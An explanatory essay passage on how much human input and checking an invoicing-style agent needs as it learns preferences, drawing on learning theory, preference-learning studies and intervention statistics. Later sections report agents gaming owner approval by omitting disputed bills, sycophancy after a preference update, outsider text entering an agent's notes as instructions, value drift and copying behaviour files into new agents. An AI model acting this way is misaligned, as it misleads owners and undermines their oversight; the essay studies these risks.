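Feedback can also improve one piece of work without teaching the agent anything lasting. If the owner says that an invoice shows the wrong tax, the agent may fix that invoice and make the same mistake on the next. Lasting learning would show up in the agent's first submissions at later levels, before any feedback on them. The pass rates by level can't show whether agents learned in this way, because each rate counts only tasks in which the agent had also passed every earlier level, and the later levels are harder by design. In the second run, the median system passed the first level in 62.5 per cent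 of tasks and all five in 8.3 per cent.

To measure learning across tasks, researchers would need to run the same system again but reset its harness before each task, as the benchmark's paper describes. The benchmark could also be used to measure learning within a task, because an agent can begin at any level with the necessary files from earlier levels already in place. Researchers could compare an agent that has worked through the first three levels with one that starts on the fourth and has only the files.

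### How to test whether novelty declines

None of these experiments measures how much a person has to tell an agent during a single long job. Researchers could measure this by giving an agent a project like the invoicing system, with about 1,000 decisions, and having someone play the owner. That person would write a full set of policies in advance and answer only from those, so that the same question always got the same answer. This design would miss wishes that an owner discovers only on seeing a draft. Studying those would require a second version of the experiment with real owners.

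The agent should have time to explore the database and the existing files before the count starts, so that the count doesn't include questions the agent could have answered itself.

One copy of the agent would keep everything the owner says. For the other, the harness would remove each answer from the history and the notes once the agent had dealt with the relevant decision. The second copy could still find some of the answers in the code it had already written. The difference between the two copies would therefore show how much it helps to remember what the owner said, but would understate how much the agent learned in total.

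The count should include every question the agent asks, every instruction the owner adds unprompted and every correction that gives the agent new information about what the owner wants. It should also include wrong guesses, since an agent can ask fewer questions by guessing instead, much as the agent in the database tasks stopped checking. To find the wrong guesses, someone would compare each decision with the owner's written policies at the end. ν(t) would then be the share of decisions around point t on which the agent asked, had to be told or guessed wrong. The researchers should also record how many minutes the owner spends, because one long explanation can take more effort than ten short answers.

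The order of the work should vary between projects so that the difficult decisions don't always come first. The researchers could then fit the curve ν(t) = ν₀ × t^(−α) to each copy's results. If α were 0.1 for the copy without memory and 0.4 for the copy with it, the later decisions would have been somewhat easier for any agent, and only the rest of the decline in ν would be due to remembering the owner's answers.

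The researchers could easily find out whether novelty declines at all, because at an α of 0.3 the job would need about 54 inputs instead of 300. They would find it much harder to tell whether the decline continues. If it stopped at decision 500, the second half of the job would need about 23 inputs, compared with 21 if it continued. Counts of this size vary by about 5 by chance, so the researchers would need around fifteen projects for the difference to reach twice its standard error, and more if the owners differed from one another.

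A longer job would be a better test of whether the decline continues past decision 500 than many short ones. In a project of 10,000 decisions, the last 9,500 would need about 440 inputs if the decline stopped at that point and about 240 if it continued, a difference that would be obvious in a single project.

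## Whether an agent can learn what a person wants from corrections

An agent can learn more from a correction than that one decision was wrong. If the owner objects to a reminder the agent sent to a hospital, the agent can rule out every policy under which sending it would have been right. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how fast a program can learn, sets limits on how many such corrections an agent should need.

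### How much one correction can rule out

Suppose the owner's wishes consist of ten yes-or-no rules, such as whether hospitals get reminders. The agent starts with 1,024 possible sets of rules and doesn't know which is the owner's. At each decision, it works out what every remaining set would require and follows the majority. If the owner corrects it, the majority was wrong, so the agent can discard at least half of the remaining sets. After ten corrections only one set can be left, and the agent makes no more mistakes.

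Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, calls this the halving algorithm and proves that with N candidates it makes at most log₂ N mistakes. This limit holds for any decisions in any order, and doubling the number of candidates raises it by only one.

The limit also doesn't depend on the number of decisions, which conflicts with Liang's model. Liang measures a task's intent in bits and assumes that every decision adds more bits. But it takes only ten bits to pick out one of 1,024 sets of rules, however many invoices the firm sends. If all 300 open decisions in the invoicing job followed from the ten policies, the owner would make at most ten corrections. The owner's effort would grow in proportion to the job only if new decisions kept depending on wishes that earlier ones had not revealed.

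Littlestone's result doesn't establish when the mistakes will happen. The agent might handle 900 routine invoices correctly and then get the first three disputed bills wrong, so a long stretch without corrections doesn't prove that it has finished learning.

How much the agent learns also depends on what the owner says. In a yes-or-no decision, "that's wrong" reveals the right answer. If there are four ways to treat a late payer, the agent would follow the most popular option among the remaining sets, and "that's wrong" might rule out only a quarter of those sets, so the agent could make up to 24 mistakes. If the owner also says which treatment is right, at most half of the sets remain after each correction, and the limit is ten again.

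### The price of never being wrong

An agent that learns from mistakes has to make some, and customers may see them. In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied a learner that is not allowed to give a wrong answer but can say "I don't know" and then be told the right one. Their simplest method starts with a set of candidate rules and asks for the answer whenever the remaining candidates disagree. Each answer rules out at least one candidate, so 1,024 candidates could require as many as 1,023 questions.

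It gets this bad if the firm has 1,024 customers and only one of them, an old friend of the owner, should never get a reminder. The cautious agent has to ask about each customer as they come up, and the friend might come last. An agent willing to make mistakes would send everyone a reminder and be wrong once. With the ten separate policies, the cautious agent would need only ten questions if each decision depended on a single policy. The number of questions depends less on the number of candidates than on how many of them a typical answer rules out.

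The cautious agent would also do far better if it could ask, "Is there anyone who should never get a reminder?" The worst case assumes it can ask only about the current customer.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum found in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions* that allowing even one mistake greatly reduces the number of questions an agent must ask. With 1,024 candidates, the agent follows the majority if fewer than 32 candidates disagree with it, and otherwise asks. Each answer rules out at least 32 candidates, so the agent can ask only about 32 times before its first mistake. That mistake leaves fewer than 32 candidates, and the agent can settle the rest by asking. Adjusting the threshold along the way lowers the limit to about 45 questions in total.

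The best mixture depends on how much worse a mistake is than a question. The table applies their formulas to 1,024 candidates. The last three columns give the total worst-case cost, counting each question as 1:

| Mistakes allowed | Most questions needed | If a mistake costs 2 | If it costs 10 | If it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| 1 | about 45 | 47 | 55 | 145 |
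| 2 | about 30 | 34 | 50 | 230 |
| 3 | about 23 | 29 | 53 | 323 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |

Asking enough questions to avoid every mistake is the best policy only if one mistake is worse than about 980 questions. A sensible agent would guess the layout of a column heading, but ask before threatening a hospital with legal action.

Some kinds of rule are easy to learn either way. Suppose a customer might have any of 20 features, such as being a hospital or having disputed a bill, and the owner wants customers with any of certain features to get a phone call instead of a reminder. This rule has more than a million possible versions. Sayedi and colleagues describe a method that asks the owner when only one feature is in doubt and assumes a phone call when several are. Its questions and mistakes together never exceed 20.

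### When the guarantees fail

These limits assume that the owner's true rules are among the candidates. If the owner also treats customers differently at Christmas, and no candidate includes a rule about Christmas, the corrections will eventually contradict all 1,024 sets. That would show that the agent's list was incomplete, but not what was missing. A language model doesn't work from an explicit list, so it might not detect that anything was missing.

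The owner's answers must also be consistent. Li and colleagues show what inconsistency costs with the example of a biased coin. To estimate how often it lands heads, to within ε and with a probability of error no greater than δ, the learner needs at most

(1 / 2ε²) × log(2/δ)

observations. Suppose the owner sometimes prefers a letter and sometimes a phone call for the same kind of customer, depending on mood. To estimate the share of phone calls to within ten percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, the agent would need up to 185 answers. A consistent owner would have to answer once.

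Finally, a person has to notice the agent's mistakes before correcting them. An opinion piece on coding agents published by O'Reilly argues that a loose request seems to save effort because the work starts at once, but that the person then has to review each result, clarify what they meant and look for the next gap. A count of corrections doesn't include the time the person spends looking for things to correct.

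A missed mistake can also mislead the agent. If it treats silence as approval, it may discard the owner's true rules because they disagree with a reminder that nobody checked. Littlestone mentions a version of the halving algorithm that changes its list only after mistakes and has the same limit on mistakes. An agent using this version wouldn't draw false conclusions from silence, but it would keep repeating the error until somebody caught it.

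### Wishes that carry over from one task to the next

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) analysed how many mistakes an agent would make while learning wishes that hold across tasks, such as the owner's reluctance to offend a regular customer. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone values from their actions.

In one model, an agent carries out a series of tasks for the same person. Each task has its own goal, R, which the agent knows. The person also has general wishes, θ, which stay the same across tasks and which the agent has to learn. The best plan is the one that scores highest on θ + R. If the agent's plan scores below the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person shows what they would have done.

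One demonstration is never enough to identify what the owner wants (θ). If the owner phones a large customer of thirty years, the reason could be loyalty or the size of the account, and the agent can't tell which until it sees how the owner treats a small customer of thirty years.

The agent represents θ as d numbers, or weights, each between −1 and 1, and begins with a region that contains every possible combination. It acts as though the centre of the region were correct. When the person demonstrates a better choice, the agent can discard the half of the region that would have ranked its own choice higher. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around what remains and starts again from the new centre. The ellipsoid also takes in some of the discarded half, so each correction shrinks the region by much less than 50 per cent. With ten weights, the guaranteed reduction is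 only about 4 per cent. The total number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) × log(4√d / ε)

As in Littlestone's result, the limit doesn't grow with the number of tasks, but it can be very high. If ε is 0.1, the agent may make about 100 mistakes with three weights and 1,065 with ten, more than the number of decisions in the whole invoicing job. Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case every method makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × log(1/ε). A better method could therefore need far fewer corrections, but it would still need more of them for people with more complicated wishes.

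The agent can learn faster if it chooses the tasks. The number of demonstrations then depends only on the accuracy it needs, not on d. An invoicing agent could do something similar by inventing cases and asking the owner how to handle them. But each demonstration in the proof includes a separate choice for every weight, so the person does more work per demonstration.

The model also leaves out much of what an owner has to explain. In it, the agent already knows the goal of every new task, and θ never changes, even if the person sees a draft that makes them want something else. Amin and colleagues write that a plan's shortfall arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person fails to notice it. That seems fair for a slightly clumsy sentence in a reminder, but not for a discount that the agent wrongly withdrew and the owner discovers a year later.

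### Asking for help when a mistake can't be undone

Learning from mistakes is a bad method when a single mistake can be catastrophic. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent gets no feedback on decisions it makes without asking, so the method doesn't require anyone to notice its mistakes.

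They first prove that this isn't enough in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who always avoids one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small groups, where the right action in one group is unrelated to the right action in any other. An agent that hasn't asked about a group can only guess what to do there. An agent would face much the same problem at a firm that has a separate unwritten understanding with each customer.

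The need for help can fall towards zero only if two conditions hold. What the mentor does in one situation must work nearly as well in similar ones, and the mentor's way of deciding must be simple enough that an agent could learn it if mistakes were harmless. In Plaut, Zhu and Russell's method, the agent asks for help at random with a fixed probability, and uses the answers to judge which candidate policies resemble the mentor's. The agent also asks for help when it plans an action that the mentor has never taken in a similar situation.

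As the job gets longer, both the share of decisions on which the agent asks and its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor approach zero. But the decline is extremely slow. If n numbers describe a situation and the job has T decisions, the method asks at random with probability T^(−1/(4n+2)):

| Numbers describing a situation | 1,000 decisions | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 22% | 10% |
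| 2 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| 10 | 85% | 80% | 72% |

The agent would also ask about unfamiliar situations. Even in the simplest case, it would ask the owner about more decisions than the 300 that were originally open. The method has to work for an agent that starts with no knowledge and meets the worst possible sequence of decisions, whereas a language model already knows how most firms send invoices. So the result shows that an agent can become self-sufficient without taking large risks, but it is a poor guide to how many questions a real agent would ask.

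Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents whose actions change what they face next and that must do the job well in addition to avoiding disaster. They give the example of a choice between two untried actions, one leading to permanent success and the other to permanent failure. The agent can't work out which is which by being cautious, but a mentor can tell it. Under similar conditions, the number of questions the agent asks and its total shortfall compared with the mentor both grow more slowly than the length of the job. Earlier guarantees of this sort assumed a finite number of situations, so an agent could eventually have asked about every one.

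The comparison is with the mentor throughout. An agent that learned perfectly from an owner who undercharges for delivery would undercharge for delivery too.

### Experiments with agents that learn preferences

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that an agent's errors fell as it interacted with a user. One version could only ask questions before acting, and another received corrections only afterwards. Success rose steeply over successive rounds whenever the agents received feedback. Asking first prevented the large early errors that the corrections-only agent had to make to learn.

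The researchers then changed the users' preferences. The agent that could only ask was now systematically wrong, but it rarely asked because its memory supplied an answer that didn't seem ambiguous. The version that received corrections recovered, because they arrived whether or not it was uncertain. If the owner shortened the wait for reminders from 21 days to 14 without telling the agent, an agent that could only ask would keep waiting 21 days without checking.

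One example from *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that a single correction is often not enough. A simulated user with a fixed profile held 20 sessions with an agent, 13 of which succeeded. The user revealed ten preferences and had to enforce them in 48 messages. If the agent had followed each preference after first hearing it, about ten messages might have been enough. This is one profile in one run, and the totals don't show whether the reminders became rarer in later sessions.

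An agent that remembers a correction still has to decide how far it applies. "Don't send that reminder to the hospital" could mean this hospital, all hospitals, or any customer the firm can't risk annoying. If the agent applies the correction too narrowly, the owner has to repeat it for the next hospital, and if it applies the correction too widely, the owner has to explain the exceptions. *TellOnce* (2026) describes a system for coding agents that turns each correction into a rule with a stated scope, which later feedback can change.

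Agents also need to decide when a question is worth the person's time. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) adds a component that tracks how often the agent's choices match what the user wants. When accuracy drops, the language model decides whether the drop is serious enough to examine individual failures, then whether it needs the user's help to understand them, and then whether to change its rules. This can spare the user some unnecessary questions. But the system needs either the user's feedback on past choices or a list of correct answers to measure accuracy, and an owner whose invoicing system is still being built has no such list.

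The effort of answering also depends on the form of the question. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025), some scripted users wanted one question at a time or a choice between options, some would answer only at the beginning, and some wanted the agent to try by itself first. One agent asked a question only after several failed attempts to reproduce a bug from a vague description. The evaluation counted this as low effort for the user.

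People also correct drafts without explaining themselves. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) examines several ways to train a model on such edits. No single method was always best, though a combination worked best in two kinds of writing. The paper leaves a study with human participants to future work.

The lack of real users is a serious weakness in this research. A scripted user has a definite list of preferences, applies them consistently and can object to every violation. Results in learning theory already show that corrections work under those conditions. A real user may forget what they said months ago, let an awkward reminder pass because it is late on Friday, or object to a draft for a reason they can't put into words. So the experiments show that agents can learn preferences under favourable conditions, but they don't test the assumptions most likely to fail.

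### How often people intervene in practice

Companies that run agents have real users, which these experiments lack. In a 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic reported that its staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. The agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months.

This decline is consistent with agents learning what people want, but it has other possible causes. Anthropic released better models during those months, and a better model needs fewer corrections from everyone, including people it has never worked for, so ν may have been lower from the start of each session. The staff may also have learned to write clearer requests over the four months.

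Users' habits also change with experience. According to the same study, new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had apparently stopped approving every action and started watching for trouble. Whether users seem to become more or less involved as they gain experience therefore depends on whether one counts interruptions or approvals.

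If an agent's error rate is stable, working out how far to trust it need not take more experience on a larger task, although Liang expects the experience needed to grow in proportion to the task. An owner who checks about 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, whether the task has 1,000 decisions or 100,000. The owner can therefore become less involved as trust grows, even if the agent learns nothing.

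A company could separate these causes with the same kind of control the memory benchmarks use, deleting the agent's stored notes about the user while keeping the model the same. If the agent had learned what the user wanted, and the user still checked its work as carefully, they would start intervening again.

Agents still need a lot of help with long tasks. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that people had intervened in more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. That figure doesn't distinguish between an engineer who restarted a stuck program and one who explained what the experiment was for, or show when in the task people intervened. If most of the explanations came in the first hour and few in the last, that would be evidence that ν fell as the agents worked.

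## What the person must still decide and check

Suppose an agent learned everything the firm's owner wants, so that no decision was novel any more. In Liang's medium simulation setting, where ν is 0.3, each decision takes about 0.84 units of human effort: 0.30 for specification, 0.05 for checking and 0.49 for correction. If ν fell to zero, the owner would no longer have to specify anything, but would still have to check the agent's work and correct the 5 per cent of routine decisions it gets wrong. Checking would take 0.05 units per decision and correction 0.10, at 2 units per error. The total of 0.15 is less than a fifth of the original effort. The owner's work on the invoicing job would fall from about 840 units to 150, but it would still grow with the number of decisions, so a job of 10,000 decisions would take 1,500 units.

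A more capable agent would leave the person less to do. Liang's high-capability agent gets 1 per cent of routine decisions wrong and catches four-fifths of its own errors. With ν at zero, it would need 0.024 units per decision, or 24 units for the invoicing job, 20 of them for checking.

Total effort would grow more slowly than the task only if the error rate kept falling as the agent worked. If the rate started at 5 per cent and fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of decisions so far, correction would take about 6 units in 1,000 decisions, instead of 100 at a constant 5 per cent, and about 20 in 10,000, instead of 1,000. The agent would also have to take over more of the decomposition, which Liang's simulation leaves out. Otherwise, an owner who divides the work into pieces of 100 decisions must define ten times as many pieces for a job ten times as large.

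Checking can grow more slowly if the owner relies on a random sample of fixed size. Suppose Liang's 0.05 means that the owner inspects one decision in twenty, and that each inspection takes one unit of effort. Checking then takes 50 units for a job of 1,000 decisions and 5,000 for a job of 100,000. A random sample of 300 decisions takes 300 units for either job, so it saves effort once a job has more than 6,000 decisions. But even if the sample contained no errors, the job of 100,000 decisions could still contain nearly 1,000.

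### Wishes that appear only with a draft

Liang doubts that novelty would reach zero for most goals, because people have latent preferences. One of Liang's examples is a request to take $10,000 and build an app that earns $100,000 a year. The request fits into one sentence, and the accounts show whether the agent succeeded. If the person doesn't care how the agent does it, the human effort stays the same however complicated the app is. But until the agent proposes it, they may not know whether they would accept an app that is legally doubtful, collapses after six months, or serves customers they can't support. Liang expects more complex work to involve more of these preferences.

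These examples don't show that it does. "Nothing of doubtful legality" is one instruction, whatever the size of the app.

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched such wishes emerge as nine software practitioners used a tool to check a language model's output. The model had picked out the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The tool suggested criteria for a good answer, which the practitioners could edit. They then marked individual answers good or bad, and the tool used their marks to choose automatic checks.

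Five of the nine practitioners wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them had required every entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they decided it was enough if most were. One practitioner twice marked an answer as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks. Another said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to judge results, but judging results helps them work out their criteria.

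It isn't clear how much of this reflects lasting wishes. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found a similar pattern among experts and ordinary users, and asks whether their criteria had changed or whether they were responding to the particular outputs they saw. After seeing outputs, participants mentioned some themes less often, perhaps because the examples had narrowed their attention. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts compared a chatbot's answers with scores from another model. When they disagreed with the scores, they mostly clarified the wording of their criteria, adjusted the scales and added guidance. These revisions still take time, but the experts may have wanted the same thing throughout.

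Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, distinguished people's priorities from their individual judgements. At Duke University, 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without knowing they would see it again. The average score rose by 0.44 on a scale of 0 to 10, which could be chance. Individual scores varied so much more that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change was more than noise. But the importance the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable.

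Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a system for selecting ideas to the first set of ratings. Its later selections seemed better, but the improvement disappeared when they adjusted for the change in how people rated the repeated idea. That adjustment is uncertain, because the change could have been due to chance. Still, an agent that treats one reaction as a permanent rule may be learning the owner's passing mood. It would do better to learn what the owner tends to care about across many decisions.

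### Whether an agent could predict them

A wish that is latent for the person can still be easy for the agent to predict. Any business adviser would guess that the client doesn't want an illegal app. An agent that knows how small firms work might also guess that the owner will object to sending a standard reminder to a customer of thirty years. In Shankar and colleagues' study, eight of the nine practitioners were pleasantly surprised by how well the model's suggested criteria matched what they wanted. They typically deleted some and added one or two of their own, so the model had predicted much of what they wanted but not all.

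General knowledge doesn't help when people mean different things by the same words. Two of the practitioners wanted no hashtags in the answers. One wanted the model to ignore a name such as Nike if it appeared as a hashtag, while the other wanted it to give the name without the symbol. The tool gave both the same check, which suited only the second. An agent would have to know something about the individual to predict such a difference.

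The best evidence that this is possible comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), for which Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed over 1,000 people for two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to survey questions. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the model was 85 per cent as accurate as people were at reproducing their own answers two weeks later, compared with about 70 per cent when it was given only facts such as age and income. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the model would have matched 68 per cent.

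Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found a much smaller benefit. Their models had each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, economic preferences and other subjects. In 19 new studies, both the people and their models answered questions on matters such as privacy, politics and hiring. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the two answers, as a share of the scale:

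| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The correlation measures how well the models told people apart, but an invoicing agent only needs to get its owner's decisions right, so accuracy matters more. Having 500 answers raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points over the model's guesses about a stranger. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise warns that a model can achieve a low average error with little information about the individual, by staying close to what people in general would say.

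The two results may differ because the tasks did. Peng and colleagues suggest that the interviews in the earlier study may have overlapped with the survey questions, though Park and colleagues describe screening for such overlap in their supplementary material. Neither study tested decisions like the owner's. A record of 200 earlier decisions about customers should be a better guide to the next one than a personality test, and if the owner's priorities are as stable as those of the Duke researchers, what the agent learns about them will last. But both studies involved predicting answers that people could give on the spot, which is easier than predicting a wish that forms only when the person sees a draft.

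An agent could also help the person discover such wishes sooner. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) compares finding unstated preferences to a game of Twenty Questions, and reports that the difficulty of finding them depends on the setting and the number of preferences. But questions only work if the person knows the answer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, trained models with simulated users who start with a vague wish, such as a poem about an animal. After seeing a draft about a dog, the user may realise they want the poem to be about a pet. Asking "What type of pet?" doesn't help if the user hasn't thought about it, but suggesting a cat might. The training rewarded the model for each wish it uncovered.

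In creative writing, one small model uncovered 45.2 per cent of discoverable wishes after this training, compared with 39.0 per cent when it was only instructed to help users explore. Kim and colleagues then had 75 people each write with one of three versions of the model. They report higher satisfaction with the trained version, which 84 per cent of its users rated at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 per cent for the ordinary model and 72 per cent for the one with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, those figures represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so the trained and ordinary models differed by one person.

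People really reversed a preference in only four of the 75 conversations. This is encouraging, because an agent can keep relying on a preference that doesn't change. But people typically spent about 15 minutes on the task, which is too short to show how often an owner changes their mind over several months.

The owner would still have to look at the options. Choosing between three drafts of a reminder, one friendly, one neutral and one firm, might take a minute and settle the tone of a thousand later reminders. But the drafts the agent shows also influence what the owner chooses. Kim and colleagues point out that people find it hard to move away from a finished-looking result, and that an assistant has more influence over people who start without any direction. If an agent shows only the draft it predicts the owner will like, the lack of an objection is weak evidence that the prediction was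 right.

### Why an agent that learns needs more checking

A sample of 300 decisions supports trust in the agent only while the agent stays the same. If the agent later changes its notes or weights, the sample describes an earlier version. Developers face the same problem. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that safety work has so far benefited from coming last, after the model has finished training. An agent that learns in use keeps changing after the tests. Chan also notes, in the conference talk abstract *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single, unchanging model.

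The cost depends on how often the owner starts again. If each inspection takes one unit:

| What the owner inspects | Job of 1,000 decisions | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision in twenty | 50 | 500 | 5,000 |
| One sample of 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| A new sample of 300 every 10,000 decisions | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| A new sample of 300 every 1,000 decisions | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

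In the last row, checking takes 0.30 units per decision, as much as specification took before the agent had learned anything. An owner who checked this much would gain nothing from having fewer questions to answer. Few owners would check every new note so strictly, and a sensible one would look mainly at what had changed.

The harness could help by running the old and new versions on the same past cases and showing the owner only the decisions that differ. If the owner has approved 500 decisions and the versions disagree on 2 per cent of them, the owner has ten to review. They must then judge whether each difference is a mistake or a lesson they asked for. When the wait for reminders changes from 21 days to 14, for example, every test that expects 21 will fail until someone updates it. Rerunning past cases also can't catch errors in kinds of decision that haven't come up yet.

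Repeated tests of this kind are the main defence against regressions, in which an update damages something that used to work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* warns that catastrophic forgetting could also affect a model's safety training. An owner could notice the wrong tax on invoices but would be unlikely to test whether the agent still refused harmful requests, so the developer would have to do that.

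Developers would find an agent that learns as it works harder to test than a new model. The agent might have months of memories by the time something goes wrong, and testers probably couldn't create realistic equivalents in advance, according to the LessWrong essay. They could fill a memory with invented records, but these would lack the chains of cause and effect that build up in real work. Testing copies of the agent at intervals during use would be more realistic, but would take a lot of resources. The essay expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will be enough if the agent learns through text and can't become very different from the version the developer tested.

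### Lessons that are wrong or come from the wrong source

An agent can learn a wrong rule and apply it for months. If the owner says that customers of thirty years should get a phone call before a reminder, the agent might write down that they never get reminders. Text from an outsider can also end up in the agent's notes, and the agent may later treat it as an instruction from the owner.

The owner can check written notes for such errors. Three hundred notes of 50 words each come to 15,000 words, or about an hour of reading at 250 words a minute. Reading only the week's new notes would take a few minutes. StepLearn's method of trying a rule before trusting it takes none of the owner's time, but it works only for rules whose effects a program can detect. If the lesson is in the weights, the owner has nothing to read and can only watch what the agent does. The same LessWrong series favours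 learning through text partly for this reason, and *angles of attack for continual learning safety* calls for methods that would make learning through text more competitive.

When an update turns out badly, the harness can restore an earlier version, but this also removes the good lessons learned since. If the owner has given 20 answers since the last good version, they have to give them again unless the harness kept them separately. Restoring the agent also doesn't recall 400 reminders it has already sent, so the owner may have to apologise to some of the customers who received them.

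To limit such damage, the harness could introduce each update in stages, with the new version handling 5 per cent of the work at first. This requires little effort from the owner but can be slow. At a firm with 1,000 decisions a month, 5 per cent is 50, so a trial of 300 decisions would last six months. A provider with millions of customers could collect 300 decisions in minutes, but only for an update that all of them share. An adapter trained on one firm's corrections can be tried out only at that firm.

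### Approval, interests and values

An agent that learns from its owner's approval may learn to get approval even when that doesn't serve the owner. Suppose the owner approves short weekly summaries at once but asks questions about long ones. The agent could learn to leave out disputed bills, so the owner would ask fewer questions but know less about what was going on. Zhang and colleagues point to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that agreed with users too readily after an update based on their preferences. The LessWrong essay cites a 2026 experiment in which an agent learned to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI, which the student wanted but probably wasn't what the student needed.

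The owner can partly guard against this by choosing which decisions to inspect, instead of relying on the agent's summary, and by watching results such as complaints and unpaid invoices. Inspecting ten decisions a week at three minutes each takes half an hour. Complaints take no time to collect, but they may arrive months after the decision, when the agent has already learned more from the same mistaken approval. Results can also be misleading, since a harsh reminder may bring in this month's payment but lose the customer next year. So the owner would sometimes have to reconsider decisions they had once approved.

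The essay's broadest concern is that learning in use could change an agent's values. Developers choose the material when they train a model, but an agent at work learns from whatever its job rewards. People whose pay depends on billable hours can become less honest about their time, and the essay suggests agents could change similarly. Agents might also reflect on conflicting goals, decide that one matters most, and save that conclusion for later sessions. If many copies share a memory, the conclusion could spread to all of them.

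These are arguments and analogies rather than measurements. They apply most to agents whose weights can change without limit and in ways nobody can interpret. According to the essay, companies are fairly unlikely to release such agents to the public. An invoicing agent with fixed weights and a file of notes can change much less. But text has its own risk, because an agent could easily copy files that define its behaviour into new agents.

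For agents that do change their weights, the essay suggests short, regular training sessions, perhaps daily, to restore the intended character. The developer could also keep the learning agent in-house and release copies only as fast as its staff could test them. Most of the human work would then fall to the developer, and the same work could serve many customers. But the owner would have to wait for the next release to benefit from lessons stored in the weights, so the agent would need to keep the owner's recent answers in its notes until then.

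### What a program can check

Automatic checks save the owner the most time where a program can compute the right answer, such as the tax on an invoice. The owner or a programmer has to write and approve the code for these checks, but the checks keep working when the agent changes, as long as the agent can't edit them.

Shankar and colleagues found that practitioners wanted to read such code before trusting it, at least when it was short. One would read about ten lines but preferred to judge longer functions by their results. Practitioners found it harder to trust checks in which a language model judged the answers, and one asked how to maintain such checks over time: "do I have to rerun this entire process?" More recent tools still need people to look at outputs. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes a tool that derives its scoring criteria from examples, because users discover what they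 care about by working through them.

Another model could check the tone of every reminder, but it might miss most of the bad ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that they and the others had written on 366 faulty programs. Most of them accepted over 96 per cent of the good feedback but typically caught less than 25 per cent of the bad. Suppose a model with those rates checked 1,000 decisions, of which 50 were wrong. It would flag about 50 decisions for the owner to review, but only about 12 of those would be wrong, and it would miss the other 38 errors. The study tested models from 2025 on one kind of task, and newer ones may do better.

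Adding more judges may not help, because models can share the same biases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that judges can agree with one another while moving away from human judgement, for instance by preferring fluent answers to accurate ones. The owner would have to compare a judge's verdicts with their own on a sample of reminders, and repeat this after replacing the judge or changing their mind about what makes a good reminder.
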